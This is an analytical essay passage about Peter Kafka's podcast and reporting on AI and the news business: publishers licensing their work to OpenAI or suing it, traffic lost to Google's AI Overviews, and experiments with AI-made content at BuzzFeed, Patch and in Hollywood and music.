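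Journalists in Business Insider's staff union later complained in a letter to OpenAI that they had repeatedly failed to get ChatGPT to link directly to their scoops, even when they told it to. MediaPost's *'Business Insider' Reporters Say OpenAI Is Not Linking To Their Scoops* quotes the letter. OpenAI had promised links as part of the deal, so if the union is right, Business Insider was getting less than the announcement suggested.

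Vox Media has also licensed its work to OpenAI, as have the Associated Press, The Atlantic, the Financial Times and The Washington Post, according to PPC Land's *Ziff Davis files major copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*. So when Kafka interviews a publisher about whether to take OpenAI's money, his employer and the company that sells his podcast's advertising have both already taken it.

Kafka disclosed both companies' deals on air in April 2025, when he interviewed A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI. He named them before his first question about the lawsuit, "just to get the disclosures out of the way". His written descriptions of two 2026 interviews, with the heads of Condé Nast and The Atlantic, mention those publishers' OpenAI deals but not the ones he had named to Sulzberger, though he may well have disclosed them aloud.

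### Whether to license or sue

Danielle Coffey, who runs the trade group News/Media Alliance, appeared on Recode Media in late November 2023, in the episode about Sam Altman's return to OpenAI. She discussed how the news industry was responding to AI models built partly from its articles. Most large publishers had not yet decided whether to work with AI companies or oppose them. That month, Coffey told Axios that taking articles from publishers' sites without paying was not fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Within a month of the episode, Axel Springer had signed a deal with OpenAI and the Times had sued it.

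If Coffey is right about the law, AI companies owe publishers for what they have already copied, and the publishers who signed deals early may have sold too cheaply. If she is wrong, those publishers got paid for something the AI companies could have used for free.

In Vox Media's *NYT publisher AG Sulzberger on Trump, OpenAi and the economy* (2025), Kafka told Sulzberger he thought the Times had spent $11 million on the lawsuit in the previous year, and asked why it didn't sign a deal and "take the money like everyone else". Sulzberger replied that the paper was not against AI. It had used AI in reporting that helped win a Pulitzer Prize, and it was turning every article into audio. He objected to a company taking everything the Times had ever published, without permission or payment, and using it to build competing products.

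Sulzberger compared this to Napster, the file-sharing service that let people copy music for free. Kafka answered that the music industry had kept shrinking even after Napster lost in court, because people went on taking music for free. Sulzberger pushed back "pretty hard", saying the industry had been in free fall until the ruling, had rebuilt steadily since, and was now much larger than before Napster.

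Kafka was closer to the truth about the timing, since recorded music sales kept falling for more than a decade after the 2001 ruling. But Sulzberger's argument does not depend on a quick recovery. Spotify and Apple had to negotiate with record companies because the law recognised the companies' rights, and Sulzberger wants publishers to have the same protection when they deal with AI companies. However, a publisher that depends on advertising may not survive ten years of waiting for the market to settle.

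Kafka then relayed the reasoning he had heard from publishers that signed licensing deals. They knew what had happened to music, expected AI to change their business whether they liked it or not, and thought signing would at least get them some money and some say over the terms. Sulzberger said many of them were privately cheering the Times on. Kafka agreed that they liked what the Times was doing, but said they didn't think it would work.

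Sulzberger thought the Times could afford to sue because its finances were stronger than other publishers' and it took a longer view. It had 11 million subscribers at the time. A victory would also help publishers that hadn't paid any of the legal bills, since they could ask for more money when they renewed their own deals.

By June 2026, the Times had spent more than $20 million on its ongoing cases against OpenAI and Microsoft and against Perplexity, an AI search company, as Tobitt reported in *New York Times chief* (2026). Sulzberger was accusing AI companies of "brazen theft" and urging other publishers to do more. The legal bill is small for a paper that spends over $2 billion a year, but few of the publishers he was addressing could afford it.

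Ziff Davis is suing OpenAI without the subscriber base that the Times has. It owns Mashable, CNET, PCMag, the games site IGN and other sites, which together publish nearly two million articles and updates a year. Kafka called his October 2025 episode on the company "Almost Everyone is Taking Money from OpenAI. Why is Ziff Davis suing them?" According to The Decoder's *Ziff Davis pushes to erase ChatGPT models trained on its articles*, the company alleged in its complaint that OpenAI had systematically copied its sites, got around technical barriers meant to keep it out, and stripped copyright notices from the articles.

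Judge Stein has since dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI broke a separate law against getting around technical protections, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases. The site called the claim a novel theory that several other plaintiffs were also trying. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI may train its models on Ziff Davis's articles, which is the question that matters most to other publishers.

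Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, instead let OpenAI train on the magazine's archive in 2024. "AI is coming. It is coming quickly," he said in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024), and he wanted The Atlantic to have a part in whatever followed. His newsroom called the agreement "a devil's bargain", according to TechStuff's *The Story* (2025).

In September 2026, Kafka asked Thompson what the deal "has and hasn't delivered", a phrase from his episode description that suggests the results were mixed. Thompson had begun to think that publishers might need to make money from a web increasingly run by bots and agents, programs that browse and act on a person's behalf. By then The Atlantic was profitable and had 1.6 million subscribers. This is weak evidence that licensing works, because the Times, which sued, has also done well with subscribers.

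### When Google stops sending readers

Kafka was worried about search traffic a year before Google put AI answers at the top of its results. In May 2023, shortly after his series on AI, he and the Axios reporter Sara Fischer were guests on The Rebooting Show, Brian Morrissey's podcast about the media business. Kafka had asked for something upbeat to balance a gloomy list of topics, but they did not come up with anything.

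He said that publishers still relied on Google to send them readers, and that AI would bury their articles under machine-made pages. The Rebooting's *Where the media business goes next*, Morrissey's newsletter about the episode, quotes him on the coming "tsunami of bullshit, whether it's good or not". He thought publishers could not prevent it by agreeing not to use AI, because the material would come from all over the world.

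Kafka also disagreed with publishers who had begun to say that the homepage was back, a claim Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, had made to him in an interview. The idea seemed "like a fantasy" to Kafka. He argued that a person who asked ChatGPT a question was even less likely to end up on any page of a publisher's site. Another speaker replied that well-known brands might still gain, because people would look for names they recognised when so much else was unreliable.

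His remark about ChatGPT has turned out to be more accurate. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that answer a question above the usual links. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) reported Pew Research Center findings that people who see one are much less likely to click through to another site. Machine-made pages may also have hurt publishers, but Google was now answering readers' questions itself.

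Both companies Kafka works with have lost traffic. In 2025, visits to Business Insider's site had fallen around 40% in a year, according to figures in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). In the same article, Helen Havlak, publisher of Vox Media's The Verge, said much of the site's decline in Google traffic coincided with the rise of AI summaries.

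AI is probably not the whole explanation. Simonetti and Blunt of The Wall Street Journal reported that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those three years. Business Insider cut about 21% of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive at the time, Barbara Peng, blamed "extreme traffic drops outside of our control".

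By the end of 2025 Kafka was treating the decline of the web as a theme of the show. He introduced *What Happens To Media When The Web Goes Away, with Tony Haile*, released that November, by describing a media business built for people who visited websites, read articles and saw ads, and asking what happens "when no one does that anymore". Haile had helped build that business. He had run Chartbeat, which shows publishers in real time what people are reading on their sites, and then started Scroll, a subscription that removed the ads from many publishers' pages.

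In March 2026, Kafka's *How Barry Diller's People Inc. learned to live without Google*, in Business Insider, covered Diller's magazine and website publisher, formerly Dotdash Meredith. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, said he had foreseen the decline in traffic from Google and moved into other kinds of business early. The article explained that publishers use "Google Zero" to mean the day when Google stops sending them readers, and reported Vogel's response that this was fine.

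The company's figures partly support him. Vogel said in AdExchanger's *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?* that Google supplied about 70% of the company's traffic around 2021. The share was 55% in the first quarter of 2024. It was 34% a year later and 25% by early 2026, according to Press Gazette's *Beyond websites*. Growth in other traffic can also lower Google's share, but total visits to the company's sites were falling too, by 13% in the last quarter of 2025.

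Over the same period, People Inc. earned more from sources that do not depend on website visits, such as events, email, licensing and social media advertising. This revenue grew 24% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and its share of digital revenue rose from 35% to 41%, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. This implies that total digital revenue grew about 6%, even though revenue tied to visits fell slightly, a respectable result for a company losing its largest source of readers. Smaller publishers would struggle to do the same, because People Inc. has famous magazine names to sell and deals with both OpenAI and Meta.

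In August 2026, Google searches were sending People Inc. 40% fewer visits than a year earlier, but they still brought in a quarter of its visits, too many for Vogel to give up. The company was still letting Google's AI read its articles because, as Fernandez explained in *People Inc. says Google search traffic is down 40%* (2026), Google's search engine and its AI collect pages in the same way, so a publisher that blocks one disappears from the other. "If we were to turn off AI, we would turn off search," Vogel said.

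Kafka raised the same problem of bargaining power with Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker. In his description of the May 2026 interview, which Audible carries, he wrote that Google traffic was disappearing and that everyone in media was trying to work out "who still has leverage". Lynch was making deals with OpenAI and other AI companies. Such deals earn money but don't bring back the readers who used to arrive from Google and might have subscribed.

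The Times has tried to avoid the problem by getting readers to come to it directly. Sulzberger told Kafka that it used its podcast The Daily and its morning newsletter to reach people elsewhere and build a habit. Kafka pointed out that every publisher says readers will seek it out for its authority. He thought this was plausible for the Times but would not work for most others. In 2025 Thompson told The Atlantic's staff to assume that traffic from Google would drop toward zero, according to the Journal story quoted in NextDraft's *Pulp Nonfiction*.

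### Whether AI can make the work itself

In February 2023 Kafka talked to Peretti about BuzzFeed's quizzes, which its writers had begun to produce with OpenAI's tools. It was his first interview about a publisher using AI to make its material, and it was fairly light. According to the description of Vox Media's *We quiz BuzzFeed's CEO about AI*, investors "love the idea" and some employees are less sure. One of the show's producers had used the technology to go on a virtual Valentine's Day date with the actor Henry Cavill, which took them to a secret rave at his father's law firm.

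The investors' enthusiasm did not last. By the time Kafka appeared on The Rebooting Show that May, BuzzFeed's shares were trading at about 50 cents and the company was worth $77 million, less than a fifth of its revenue for the previous year. BuzzFeed's problems began long before its AI quizzes, so the fall in its share price doesn't show whether AI can help publishers. It does suggest that cheaper quizzes would not rescue a publisher that had too few ways to make money from its readers.

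Patch, a network of local news sites, went much further. Kafka titled his September 2025 episode about it "Patch's AI Experiment: Thousands of Newsletters, Zero Humans". Local newsletters are a sensible place to try this, since many towns are too small to pay for a reporter, and some of what residents want to know, such as when the council meets, is already public. But these newsletters can only include information that somebody has already published, and the program that assembles them can't attend council meetings or ask officials difficult questions.

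Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, partly over who would control AI. On The Rebooting Show, one speaker called AI "a total red herring" in the dispute. The transcript doesn't label its speakers, but the conversation suggests this was Kafka. He argued that the studios naturally didn't want to give up the right to use AI when nobody knew what it might become, and that the real issue was simply that the studios wanted to pay less and the writers wanted to earn more.

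He was probably right that pay mattered most. But the contract that ended the strike that September limited studios' use of AI, so the writers evidently thought AI was worth bargaining over. In the same week, Kafka interviewed Casey Bloys, the head of HBO, about the strikes and AI.

Charlie Brooker had already imagined AI-generated television in *Black Mirror* when Kafka interviewed him in June 2023. Kafka credited him with an astonishing record of anticipating events. Brooker told him that, despite the show's reputation, he did not hate technology, and that his problem was with the people who use it. That view gave Vox Media's piece its title, *Black Mirror creator Charlie Brooker says tech isn't our problem*. It also fits the writers' strike fairly well, since the writers' immediate fear was what studios would do with AI to save money.

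Robert Kyncl, the chief executive of Warner Music Group, had been on the other side of such negotiations at YouTube, where he made deals with music companies. Kafka interviewed him on stage at the Code conference in autumn 2023, and took the episode's title from Kyncl's view that AI-made songs would arrive "whether you like it or not". According to the description in My Podcast Data, Kyncl saw AI as both a tool and a threat to the company's intellectual property.

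A record company can hold both views more comfortably than a musician can. If AI songs are coming anyway, Warner can try to charge for the recordings they draw on, much as record companies came to charge streaming services, while a session player whose work the software replaces has much less to sell.

Kevin Reilly, a former head of entertainment at NBC and Fox who had moved into AI, came on Channels in November 2025 for an episode Kafka titled "Kevin Reilly got to the top of the TV heap. Now he's in AI". Reilly knew what studios pay for and where they might save. He also had a business reason to think AI would be useful to studios, as Peretti had when he promoted the quizzes.

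Kafka has become less interested in whether machines can produce passable work and more interested in whether audiences mind. In his Audible description of the May 2026 interview with Charlie Warzel, he asked whether people care that a machine wrote a post or produced a video, or whether they "only care when the slop gets in the way". Slop usually means low-quality AI material. The second answer would worry a publisher more, because readers who don't mind who wrote something have little reason to pay extra for a reporter.
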